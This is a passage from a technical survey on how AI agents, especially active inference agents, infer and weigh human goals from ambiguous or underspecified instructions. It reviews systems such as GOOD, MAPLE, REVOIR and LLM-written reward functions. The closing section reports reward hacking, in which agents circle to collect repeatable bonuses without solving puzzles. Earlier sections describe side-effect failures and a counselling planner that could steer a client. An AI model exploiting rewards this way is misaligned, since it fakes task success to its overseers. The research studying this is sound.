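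Simply obeying the client is not an attractive alternative, because many people in precontemplation say they want to be left alone, and a counsellor who took that literally could never raise the subject of a dangerous habit. In *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling*, Resnicow, Delacroix and colleagues (2022) draw a reasonable line: counsellors should encourage a genetic test when it offers a clear medical benefit, and stay neutral when its value depends on what the patient cares about, as with a test for Huntington's disease. Most people would count smoking as a case for encouragement, but PUMA's prompt treats every client as one.

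### Letting the client set the distribution

In one of Luo and colleagues' simulated conversations, the client smoked and was anxious about the side effects of an inhaler for Sarah, a schoolchild with asthma. Two rival counsellors asked much the same question for 20 turns. PUMA instead explored the worry, gave information about inhalers, then turned the conversation to second-hand smoke. The client said they smoked only while Sarah was at school, and by the eighth turn was asking for help quitting.

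Suppose the client had said at the start, "I'm not ready to quit, but I want to keep smoke away from Sarah." The table compares log-preferences (up to a constant) that a stop-smoking program might choose with ones based on the client's sentence. The last two columns give invented probabilities for the client's next reply.

| Next reply | Program's preferences | Client's preferences | Probability if asked about quitting | Probability if asked about smoke at home |
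|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to quit | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Plans to keep smoke away from Sarah | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| No plan | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If both questions are equally informative, the counsellor asks the one with the higher average log-preference. Under the program's preferences, asking about quitting scores 1.3 and asking about smoke at home scores 0.9. Under the client's, the scores are 0.2 and 1.2, so the counsellor asks about smoke at home instead, even though its beliefs and predictions are the same. A translator might reasonably object that quitting would protect Sarah too, and raise the value of quitting from 0 to 2. The scores would then be 1.0 and 1.4, so the counsellor would still ask about smoke at home.

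Using these numbers in PUMA would require other changes besides a new C. Its stages describe readiness for one change, but this client is in precontemplation about quitting and in preparation about smoking away from Sarah. The system would need to track readiness for the client's goal. Its actions would also need topics, because both questions in the table count as "open question" in the list of 17.

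An undecided client, such as the person in Miller's example who is deciding whether to have children, is harder still. A translator might value a reason for and a reason against at 1 each, and a reply that adds nothing at 0. These equal values can still bias the conversation. Suppose the client gives a reason for having children 80% of the time when asked for one, but a reason against only 50% of the time. If both questions are equally informative, the planner will ask for reasons in favor at every turn and, if Miller is right, talk the client into having children. Miller's remedy is to give both sides equal attention. As with "Bring me one cup", the agent would need an observation channel that keeps count, in this case of the reasons given on each side, and a preference for keeping the two counts close.

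## Ambiguous instructions: keeping several readings of the goal

"Put the cup away" could mean putting it in the cupboard or in the dishwasher. If a translator picks one reading, the planner receives a preference distribution that doesn't reflect the ambiguity, and pursues it as firmly as if the speaker had spelled it out. A translator could instead keep several readings, weight each by how likely it is that the speaker meant it, and adjust the weights as the speaker says more.

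Two systems built on language models do something like this. One weighs goals written as sentences, and the other weighs sets of numbers that describe a person's priorities. Neither is an active inference agent, but either could help translate goals for one.

### Goals as sentences

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe a system called GOOD, which they first presented at a workshop in 2024. It applies Bayes' rule to goals:

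P(g | u) ∝ P(u | g) P(g)

Here g is a candidate goal and u is what the person said. The difficult part is P(u | g), the probability that somebody with goal g would say u. GOOD prompts a language model to role-play a person who wants g, then adds up the model's scores for the words the person used. "I'd like something sweet" should score higher when the model plays someone who wants cocoa than when it plays someone who wants noodles.

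Each round of conversation has five steps.

1. A language model asks a question and the person answers.
2. The system scores the answer under every goal on its list. One entry is an "unspecified goal", for which the model plays a person without any stated wish.
3. If the unspecified goal scores highest, a language model proposes new goals. "I'd like something refreshing" would trigger this step, because it suits neither cocoa nor noodles.
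4. The system removes goals that no longer fit the conversation.
5. It scores the remaining goals again and passes the most likely ones to a language model that plans the actions.

To test the scoring alone, Ma and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with five answers each and reworded every answer four ways, giving 20 candidate goals per question. A small Llama 3 model ranked a rewording of the correct answer first 94.4% of the time, and a larger one 88.3%. But the models were scoring the correct answer itself, so they only had to find a goal with the same meaning. An ambiguous instruction is harder because its words fit two or more goals about equally well.

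The researchers also tested the whole GOOD system on grocery shopping and a simulated household robot, with a language model playing the user. Human raters judged its results significantly better than those of a version that kept a list of goals but asked a language model which was most likely. The raters did not judge GOOD's results significantly better than those of a planner that read the whole conversation and kept no list of goals. GOOD's clearest advantage over that planner is that people can read its list of possible goals.

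*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) later compared GOOD with its own system, BALI, in 967 simulated cooking sessions. BALI also watches what the person does and plans several steps ahead. Without asking questions, it identified the recipe in 57.5% of time steps, compared with 56.7% for GOOD, but caused 4.9 unnecessary steps per session instead of 13.4. Planning therefore reduced unnecessary steps even when the guesses about the goal were no better. When BALI could ask questions, it asked about two per session, identified the recipe 75% to 79% of the time, and caused three or four unnecessary steps.

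GOOD's role-play scores require numbers that many commercial models do not provide. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, replaced the scores with a tournament. A language model compares the goals two at a time and picks the more likely one, and the system estimates each goal's win rate. This makes the goals easy to rank but hard to weight, which is a problem for an agent that averages over readings. A single comparison gives the same result whether the two readings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.99 and 0.01.

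### Goals as weights

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, describe a system that starts from a list of concepts, such as the speed, safety and scenery of a driving route. Each route τ gets a score:

U(τ) = Σ w_c · s_c(τ)

Here s_c(τ) is how well the route satisfies concept c, and w_c is how much the person cares about it. MAPLE learns a probability distribution over the weights in three steps.

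1. A language model reads the instruction and writes a set of weights. It does this several times with some randomness, and weights close to these samples get a higher starting probability.
2. The system shows the person two routes that it can't confidently rank. The person picks one or skips the question, and can explain why.
3. The system updates the distribution with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of choosing route A over route B are exp(β(U(A) − U(B))). The number β sets how consistently people choose the better route. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

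After five comparisons from simulated people, MAPLE correctly predicted preferences between unseen routes 85% to 88% of the time, depending on the language model. B-REX, an existing method that learns from comparisons alone, was right 79% of the time. In a simulated household, the figures were 83% to 92% for MAPLE and 82% for B-REX. MAPLE's advantage on routes shrank with more comparisons, so the instruction was most useful when there was little other evidence.

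The comparisons hardly changed the ratios between the weights. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the language largely settled these ratios and that the comparisons mainly adjusted the weights' overall size. Wen's laboratory robot needed both the ratios and the overall size to behave sensibly. MAPLE's results suggest that a translator might get the ratios from a sentence and the size from a few comparisons.

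However, a bad starting estimate can be hard to correct. In the household test, GPT-4o-mini badly misread some instructions. Even after five comparisons, plans based on its weights fell 3.90 short of the best plan, measured by the person's true preferences, compared with 1.40 for B-REX. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a similar problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot keeps its initial estimates only for features that the person demonstrated well and treats the rest as unknown. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. A translator could likewise keep its starting distribution wide for any concept that the instruction leaves unclear.

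MAPLE's starting distribution also handles distinct readings poorly. It assigns less probability to a set of weights the farther those weights are, on average, from the language model's samples. Suppose "take the good road" could mean the scenic one or the safe one, and six of ten samples put all the weight on scenery while four put it all on safety. If MAPLE measures straight-line distance, one of the options Mahmud and colleagues suggest, equal weights on scenery and safety are closer to the samples on average than safety alone. MAPLE would then initially assign more probability to a compromise that nobody meant than to the safety reading.

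The simulated people could answer about 64% of all route comparisons but only 43% of the ones MAPLE prioritized, because routes that are hard for the system to rank are often hard for a person too. Using a language model to screen out difficult questions raised the 43% to 58%.

### Connecting them to an active inference agent

Neither GOOD nor MAPLE computes expected free energy. GOOD passes its most likely goals to a language model, and MAPLE passes its weights to a route planner or similar algorithm.

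GOOD already has weighted readings, but each reading is a sentence, so a translator would still have to write a preference distribution for each. The designer could then make the intended reading a hidden state of the agent's generative model. The weights would be the agent's initial beliefs about that state (D), and the role-play scores would be the likelihood (A) for an observation channel that carries the person's words. Asking a question would be an ordinary action with some information gain.

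MAPLE is closer, because its scores convert directly into a preference distribution over routes:

C(τ) ∝ exp(β U(τ))

The difference between two routes' log-preferences is then the log-odds of the person choosing one over the other. For example, somebody who picks the safer of two routes 88% of the time prefers it by 2 nats. But this measures the strength of a preference by how consistently the person chooses. Somebody who always chooses the shorter of two otherwise identical routes might care very little about the difference, yet their choices would push the gap in log-preference towards infinity.

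### Two ways to average

An agent with several readings of a goal still has to choose one action. Suppose a robot can put a cup in any of three places. In reading 1, which has a weight of 0.6, the speaker wants the cup stored with the clean ones. In reading 2, which has a weight of 0.4, the cup is dirty and needs washing.

| Place | Reading 1 (0.6) | Reading 2 (0.4) | Average probability | Average log-preference |
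|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.48 | −2.90 |
| Dishwasher | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −1.89 |
| Sink | 0.15 | 0.199 | 0.17 | −1.78 |

Averaging the probabilities favors the cupboard, while averaging the log-preferences favors the sink, which neither reading ranks first.

The literature on combining forecasts calls these methods linear and logarithmic pooling. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines linear pooling as the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, and logarithmic pooling as their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. One high probability is enough to keep an arithmetic mean high, so the cupboard gets 0.48 from reading 1 alone and reading 2 cannot lower that. A geometric mean drops sharply if any probability is close to zero. Reading 2 gives the cupboard only 0.001, which takes 2.76 nats off its log score even after multiplying by 0.4. *Probabilistic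 Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the extreme case as a "veto effect", in which a zero from any member with nonzero weight makes the combined probability zero, so even a reading with a weight of 1% could rule out the cupboard by giving it zero probability.

*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes the two pools more formally using KL divergence, which depends on the order of its two distributions. The linear pool minimizes the average divergence from the individual distributions to the combined one, which is large if the combined distribution gives low probability to something that one of them makes likely. The logarithmic pool minimizes the average divergence in the other direction, which is large if the combined distribution gives high probability to something that one of them makes very unlikely.

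Risk in active inference uses that second direction, because it measures the divergence from the predicted outcomes to the preferred ones. If an agent calculates its risk under each reading and takes the weighted average, the result is

Σ w_r KL( q(o | π) ‖ C_r(o) ) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ C_log(o) ) + constant

where w_r is the weight of reading r, C_r is its preference distribution, and C_log is the logarithmic pool. So an agent that treats the reading as a hidden state will put the cup in the sink. It will choose the cupboard only if the translator merges the readings into one distribution with a linear pool before planning starts.

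The sink is a reasonable choice if a dirty cup among the clean ones would be a serious nuisance, but that choice depends heavily on the smallest number in the table. If reading 2 gave the cupboard 0.02 instead of 0.001, with the extra probability taken from the dishwasher, the log average would favor the cupboard too. A language model asked how acceptable the cupboard is for a dirty cup might give either number. The linear pool is much less sensitive to this error, but it also barely distinguishes an outcome that would be a disaster under reading 2 from one that would be mildly annoying.

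The agent's choice also depends on the weights. With these numbers, an agent using the log average favors the sink when the weight of reading 1 is between about 0.56 and 0.76, and the cupboard above that. An agent using the linear pool switches from the dishwasher to the cupboard at about 0.52 and never chooses the sink.

### When to ask

The robot could also ask the speaker which reading is right. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, give a rule for deciding whether this is worthwhile. Let R be the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve with its current beliefs. It should ask when

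R(now) − E[ R(after the answer) ] > λ × cost of asking

where λ converts the cost into the units of the loss.

In the cup example, the loss is the negative log-preference. If the robot acts without asking, it chooses the sink, with an expected loss of 1.78 nats. After a perfect answer, it would choose the cupboard or the dishwasher, each with a preferred probability of 0.80 under the right reading, so its loss would be 0.22 nats. The answer reduces the expected loss by about 1.56 nats, so the robot should ask if asking adds less loss than that. If the answer pointed to the wrong reading 10% of the time, perhaps because of a noisy microphone, it would still reduce the expected loss by 1.13 nats.

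The information gain from a perfect answer is only 0.67 nats, and it would be the same if both readings favored the cupboard and the answer made no difference to what the agent did. BALI has this weakness because it decides whether to ask by comparing its uncertainty about the goal with a penalty for interrupting. Standard active inference agents have a related problem. They compare fixed sequences of actions, which cannot branch on an answer, so they would value the question at 0.67 nats and miss the 1.56 nats that come from acting on the answer. An agent that planned separately for each answer would count both, for a total of 2.23 nats. If asking carried a penalty of 1 nat, only this agent would ask.

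Dutta and colleagues mostly tested simpler rules. In one test, a language model wrote product descriptions for users with hidden style preferences, and could first ask about tone, length and format. To choose questions, it weighted its uncertainty about each choice by how much that choice mattered, then divided by the question's cost. The weights were set by hand. When the model could ask up to two questions, 9 of 24 descriptions met the requirements, compared with 1 of 24 when it asked none. Their question-asking games gave every observation equal preference, so expected free energy reduced to information gain and the preference distribution had no effect.

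Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a rule based on expected loss more directly in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of what the user might mean. It simulates the user's reply to a possible question, estimates how much that reply would improve its response, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. On ambiguous factual questions, versions that asked in order to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but, with GPT-5.4-mini, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked less when they had more time to think, even though asking too little made their answers worse. REVOIR also did well on household tasks with unstated conditions.

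Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that asking may be unnecessary if the speaker can correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose the only harm from a misplaced cup is the trouble of correcting the robot. If the robot tries the cupboard first, the speaker has to correct it only 40% of the time, so this is better than asking as long as a correction is less than 2.5 times as much trouble as a question. The robot also no longer has a reason to choose the sink, because the speaker would have to correct that choice under both readings.

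An agent can settle some doubts without asking the speaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built an agent that imagines several versions of the user's goal and asks the user only if they lead to different next actions. If the goal is clear but the right action is not, it looks up the missing facts. In the customer-service tasks they studied, only 10.9% of 19,022 recorded steps concerned information that had to come from the user. The agent completed 28.2% of its tasks, 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method. In the cup example, the robot might resolve even a doubt about the goal this way, by looking to see whether the cup is dirty.

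### When the right reading is missing

All these calculations assume that the speaker's meaning is on the robot's list of readings. Suppose the speaker is moving house and wants the cup in a packing box. The robot's weights for the dishwasher and the cupboard still add up to 1, so evidence against the dishwasher makes it more confident in the cupboard.

If the robot considers only reading 1, it also has no reason to ask, because its expected loss is 0.22 nats either way. Reserving 10% of the weight for "something else" doesn't help if that reading has a uniform preference distribution, which adds the same amount to every option's score. The robot has to assume that an unknown reading would have definite preferences. For example, it could assume that the speaker might want any one of the three places, and give that place a preferred probability of 0.80 and the other two 0.10 each. A perfect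 answer would then reduce the expected loss by 0.14 nats, which justifies asking if the question itself adds less than that. Somebody would still have to add the packing box to the robot's outcomes.

GOOD includes an unspecified goal to catch cases where the correct goal is missing from the list. Including it lowered the small model's accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.2%, which shows that it rarely raises a false alarm. But the correct goal was always on the list in that test, so the result doesn't show whether it can detect a missing goal. It would probably miss the packing box, since people would naturally say "put the cup away" under either of the readings already listed.

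Ma and colleagues' later tournament got all 30 questions right when the correct goal was guaranteed to be among the candidates. When a language model had to generate the candidates, accuracy fell to 33.3%, about the same as asking a model for the answer directly (36.7%). Some of the drop must come from the questions being harder without answer choices, but better ranking cannot recover a goal that is missing from the candidates.

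Other systems assume that the problem does not arise. Mahmud and colleagues treat instructions that need new concepts as beyond the scope of MAPLE, though they suggest ways to add such concepts. In *MIGU*, Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026) describe a robot that combines speech with pointing to work out which object a person means, and they assume that the robot's representation of the scene includes that object. Before deciding whether to ask, the robot keeps only enough of the most likely candidates to cover at least 90% of the probability, so it can discard the right one. Any question it asks is a yes-or-no question about the remaining candidates, such as whether the person means the red one. An open question such as "Where should the cup go?" would take the speaker longer to answer than "Is the cup dirty?", but it allows an answer that was not among the candidates, such as "in the box by the door".

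## Underspecified instructions: household tasks with unstated preferences

People leave out much of what they want because they expect the listener to know it. Someone who says "Prepare an apple" may want it washed, sliced or left whole on the table, and another person may want something else. A translator can look for the possible readings of an ambiguous instruction in its words, but for an underspecified one it needs another source of information, such as what the person has done before.

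*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models use this kind of evidence. The version presented at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, includes newer models such as GPT-5.5.

### Finding the rule behind three recordings

The tasks take place in 50 simulated homes, offices and shops. In each one, the model gets three recordings of earlier behavior, a new scene, and an instruction that leaves out the preference. The recordings have no labels and show more than one habit, so the model has to work out which one applies to the new scene.

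Of the 290 possible preferences, 75 concern the details of an action, such as filling a cup halfway, and 135 concern how to handle or store kinds of things, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge. The other 80 concern the order of tasks, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it. The main experiments covered storage and order.

In one example, the hidden preference is "put fruit on the bed". The recordings show oranges, apples and other fruit going to a bed, while a DVD and a pen go to a table and a textbook goes to a bookshelf. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. GPT-4.1, one of the older models tested, put the two fruits on the bed and left the pencil alone. Llama 3 8B put all three on the bed, so it had learned the destination but not the category.

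The researchers compared planning directly from the recordings, planning from a preference the model had first stated in a sentence, and planning from the correct preference. The table gives the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each plan into the correct one. Correct plans averaged about 16 actions for storage and 36 for order. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the recordings as video, and the other two models received them as a log of actions.

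| | Directly from recordings | After stating a preference | From the correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, GPT-5.5 | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Storage, Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.72 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| Storage, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Order, GPT-5.5 | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Order, Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.47 | 13.84 | 9.17 |
| Order, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |

Given the correct preference, these models planned storage tasks almost perfectly. They also understood the instructions, since every language model tested followed the literal instruction more than 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding out the preference, not planning. This is clearly right for storage tasks. On order tasks, however, GPT-5.5 made 12.48 errors when it guessed the preference and still made 9.77 when given the correct one, so most of its errors came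 from planning.

Much of the improvement in the middle column came from asking the model to consider preferences at all, because the prompt for direct planning did not mention them. When the researchers told Gemini to work out the preference silently, its storage errors fell from 8.72 to 4.56, and writing the preference down lowered them only to 4.28. Writing it down helped more with order errors, which remained at 15.73 with silent reasoning. A written rule may keep the model from omitting a small step in a long plan. When Gemini planned directly, it often cut the fruit without washing it first.

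Xu and colleagues also measured how often the models named the right preference. GPT-5.5 named it in 92.5% of storage tasks and 78.0% of order tasks. Without the recordings, those rates fell to 82.0% and 18.7%, and its average fell from 85.3% to 50.4%. General knowledge therefore helped a lot with where things go but very little with the order in which to do tasks.

Preferences in real households would probably be harder to guess, because the prompt gave the model a list of all the possible preferences to choose from, and nobody has such a list for a real person. The 82.0% is also surprisingly high for guesses about an unknown user. If half of the simulated users kept eggs in the fridge and half in the pantry, no model could guess right more than half the time. The instruction and the scene probably narrowed the choice considerably.

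### Why a stated preference survives a change of room

The instruction "Wash fruit before cutting it" leaves out the tile color and sink position, so it still applies in another kitchen. A model that imitates a video of the task can learn behavior that depends on those details.

Xu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing tests in the recorded room with tests in a new one. In the new room, GPT-5.5's accuracy at naming preferences about order fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and Gemini's fell from 68.2% to 52.1%. The models that watched video also tended to succeed on different test cases in the two rooms, which suggests that they had learned something about the room as well as the rule.

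However, every model had to state the preference, so this comparison tests text against video as input and does not compare stating a preference with imitating behavior. The planning results, which come from new scenes, are more direct evidence. The strongest models made roughly half as many errors when they stated a preference first. Without planning results for familiar rooms, it is hard to tell how much of that advantage comes from better transfer.

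A preference distribution can transfer in the same way if its observation channels record semantic properties, such as whether the fruit is clean. That channel works in any kitchen, while the goal images that Fujii and Murata used would have to be retaken in each one. Like "Bring me one cup", "wash before cutting" needs a channel that records what the robot has already done.

### Three defaults for an unmentioned channel

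Active inference robots have mostly avoided this problem because designers specify their goals in full. For example, the robot in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) outperformed earlier systems on three long household tasks in simulation. Its goals were pairs of coordinates for each object's start and destination. Its designers built obstacle avoidance into the motor controller rather than the goals.

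The instruction "Clean the kitchen" gives the translator no coordinates, but the planner needs a number for every outcome in every channel. Suppose the counter is dirty and has a drinking glass on it, and a carton of eggs is still in a shopping bag on the floor. The speaker has asked for a clean counter, which the translator scores 4 nats higher than a dirty one. The translator can assign values to the outcomes for the glass and the eggs in three ways.

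- Flat: every outcome gets 0.
- Peaked on the present state: an intact glass and eggs in the bag get 3 each, and everything else gets 0.
- General knowledge: an intact glass gets 4 and a broken one 0. Eggs get 3 in the fridge, 1 in the pantry and 0 in the bag.

This speaker agrees about the glass but keeps eggs in the pantry, so the values for fridge and pantry should be swapped.

The robot can wipe the counter hurriedly or carefully. If it hurries, it will knock the glass, which will break if it is fragile. The robot assigns a 30% probability to the glass being fragile, so it would gain an expected 0.61 nats of information from knocking it. Each score in the table is the sum of information gain and pragmatic value, omitting constants such as the value of a clean counter. Higher scores are better, and only scores in the same column are comparable.

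| Policy | Flat | Present state | General knowledge | Speaker's own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry, leave the eggs | 0.61 | 5.71 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Take care, leave the eggs | 0 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Take care, eggs to fridge | 0 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| Take care, eggs to pantry | 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |

With the flat default, the robot hurries. It has no preference about damage but still seeks information, which it can get only by knocking the glass. Sajid and colleagues present this as a strength of active inference, because an agent without preferences still has a reason to explore. In a kitchen, though, a flat channel can make the robot slightly favor an action that may break something.

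Reinforcement learning has a similar default. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) describes it as a special case of active inference in which the agent has a precise preference only for reward and very imprecise preferences over all other outcomes. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed the consequences in small simulated rooms. A robot rewarded only for reaching a purple door walked straight through a vase on the way.

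With the default peaked on the present state, the robot protects the glass but leaves the eggs in the bag. It may not even clean, because wiping the counter wets the sponge and uses some of the spray. If the translator puts 3 nats on the present state of both the sponge and the bottle, cleaning loses 6 nats and gains only 4.

This default can also make a robot interfere with things that change on their own. In one of Shah and colleagues' rooms, a toy train ran around a track, and a robot penalized for any change from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it in place. Similarly, a kitchen robot that preferred the wall clock's current reading would have a reason to stop it. When the penalty was instead based on differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, the robot left the train running. But this penalty also discouraged it from putting in a new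 battery when the train needed one, which the owner would have wanted.

Relying on general knowledge works best in this example, even though it puts the eggs in the fridge instead of the pantry. The speaker would rate the fridge 2 nats below the pantry but still above the bag. But a wrong guess can be much worse than leaving things alone. A jar of sourdough starter looks a lot like spoiled food, and a robot that throws it away cannot undo the mistake. A translator could rely on general knowledge for changes that are easy to reverse, such as moving eggs, and otherwise prefer the present state.

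### How reliable general knowledge is

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. It covered 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for those that apply only in particular circumstances, such as warning travelers about bad weather. Many household preferences also depend on circumstances, such as "Don't run the dishwasher while the baby is asleep."

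These guesses also changed when the models were updated. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. A household robot could similarly start putting eggs somewhere else after an update. If its translator writes an explicit preference distribution, the designer can compare the numbers from before and after the update. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed more requirements correctly.

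Stating every preference doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the researchers' tests, adding more requirements to a prompt reduced compliance with them by as much as 19%. In an active inference agent, this limit would apply to the translator but not to the planner, which uses every number it receives.

A translator can also confuse how common a preference is with how strong it is. Suppose 88% of households keep eggs in the fridge. Using 0.88 and 0.12 as preferred probabilities would put the fridge 2 nats above the pantry for every household, although a household's preference doesn't depend on what other households do. It makes more sense to treat the type of household as a hidden state, as with the known readings of an ambiguous instruction, and use 0.88 and 0.12 as the agent's initial beliefs about that type.

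The robot can then learn from what it sees. Suppose pantry households put eggs in the pantry 90% of the time and fridge households do so 10% of the time. After seeing eggs go into the pantry once, the robot should assign a 55% probability to this being a pantry household. That probability rises to 92% after a second observation and 99% after a third. Three recordings, the number Xu and colleagues used, would be plenty here because the robot knows which habit to watch for.

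Shah and colleagues' method infers people's preferences from the state in which they have left a room. If a vase is still intact where people often walk, they have probably been avoiding it. An agent using the method avoided the vase, left a train running and replaced its battery. But it broke a vase that was far from anyone's usual path, because people could have left that one intact without caring about it. The researchers gave the agent a full model of how each room worked and a hand-written list of features that might matter.

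Another clue is a change in someone's behavior that the instruction does not explain. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who takes different routes to throw away a can in two scenes, one of which contains a laptop. The system describes both scenes to a language model, tells it that the behavior differed, and asks for possible reasons with probabilities. One reason might be "avoid electronics." If no reason stands out, the robot asks the person. A translator could use such a list to decide which channels need preferences before it sets any numbers.

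### What a different wording would have done

After seeing the result, a user may wonder whether a better instruction would have prevented the problem. Trying the new wording does not settle this, because the outcome also depends on chance. The language model may choose different words the second time, and conditions in the world may have changed. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026; presented at ICML) describes a five-step method that tries to hold chance fixed.

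1. The user edits the original request.
2. The system recovers the chance events of the first run. It already has the random numbers that the language model used. To estimate the conditions in the environment, it uses a neural network trained on a simulator.
3. The language model turns the new request into actions, using the old random numbers.
4. The simulator predicts the results of those actions under the estimated conditions.
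5. The language model writes a report on the results, again with the old random numbers.

Steps 3 and 5 rely on a standard way of drawing random samples. The model chooses the word v with the highest value of

ln P(v) + U(v)

where P(v) is the word's probability and U(v) is a random number from a Gumbel distribution. This selects each word with exactly its intended probability. To see what a new request would have produced, the system changes P and keeps U.

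The test used a simulated 5G base station. A small Llama 3 model turned requests into settings, such as the number of users and the traffic each one needed, then reported on the network's speed and delays. In 100 test cases, GPT-4 judged which of three predicted reports was closest to the true one. It picked the new method's report 92% of the time, the report from a fresh run of the whole system 8% of the time, and never the one from a fresh run in the simulator. The new method's error in predicting network speed was 0.15, versus 0.28 and 0.33 for the two alternatives.

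Farzaneh and colleagues can also produce a set of reports with a statistical guarantee. The system generates reports one at a time, keeps those that are good enough and different enough from each other, and stops when the best one passes a threshold. It sets its thresholds using past cases with known answers. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, and with high confidence the share of sets without an adequate report stays below it. If no thresholds meet this requirement, the system gives no answer. A less realistic simulator made the predictions worse and made the system generate more reports, but the guarantee still holds because it depends on the known answers.

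Those answers would be hard to get in a home, where events can't be repeated with only the instruction changed. The researchers obtained them by rerunning the "real" network with the same random seed, which was possible only because that network was also a simulation. They also used a language model to classify reports as adequate or not, so the guarantee depends on those classifications. The edits changed one or two explicit settings, such as the number of users, and the researchers discarded unclear requests. They did not test what happens when a user adds a condition that the first request left out.

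An active inference agent already has some of what this method needs. Its generative model can serve as the simulator, and it updates its beliefs about hidden conditions after every observation. If the robot in the tea example spills the tea, it infers that the hallway was probably cluttered, and it can use that belief to work out what would have happened under another policy. If it samples its policies, it can also keep the random numbers it drew, with −G in place of ln P.

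Suppose the robot set off with the tea, and the speaker wonders whether a firmer "don't spill it" would have kept it in the kitchen. With the original preferences, the robot sets off 59% of the time. If the firmer wording lowers the value of a spill from −2 to −3, it sets off 47% of the time. With the original random numbers held fixed, only 21% of the robots that set off would have stayed under the firmer wording. A fresh run with that wording would keep the robot in the kitchen 53% of the time, but this overstates the wording's effect, since many of those robots would have stayed only because they drew different random numbers.

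## Language models that write reward functions, and whether preferences are easier

Researchers have asked language models to write reward functions since at least 2023, so there is more evidence about this task than about writing preference distributions. Much of that evidence also applies to preference distributions, because a short formula converts most reward functions into them. Active inference researchers still disagree about whether specifying preferences avoids the work of designing rewards.

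### Propose, train, inspect, revise

Three systems from 2023 established the approach. In Language to Rewards, a language model wrote rewards and a planner computed a robot's movements from them. Text2Reward produced reward code from a task description and a compact summary of the environment. Eureka generated hundreds of candidate functions, trained simulated robots on them in parallel, and used the best ones to produce new candidates.

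Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that such systems give little insight into why the bad candidates fail. They looked for the causes in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it earns a reward only at the end. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 writes extra rewards for progress along the way.

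1. The language model reads a description of the puzzle and writes a reward function in Python.
2. An agent trains with this function for 500 episodes.
3. A program compares the agent's average reward with its success rate. High reward with few successes suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without solving the puzzle.
4. The language model receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version.

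Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to three times, and then an agent trains for 3,000 episodes with the final function. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Puzzle | No extra reward | One attempt | With revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door, goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Key, door, box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
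| Gap in a lava field | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the first puzzle, the results of single attempts had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Results for agents trained with the same reward function differed by less than one point, so nearly all the variation came from what the language model had written. On the last two puzzles, agents did better without any extra reward.

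One of the most damaging mistakes was a bonus that the agent could collect again and again. One function paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, solving the puzzle about 5% of the time. Other functions misread the interface, for example by attaching a bonus to the wrong action number. There is a known safeguard against circling. In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that an extra reward never changes the best policy if it has the form

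F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns a value to each state, s and s′ are successive states, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Without discounting, an agent that walks in a circle ends with the Φ it started with, so the bonuses cancel out. Wang and colleagues did not require the language model to use this form.

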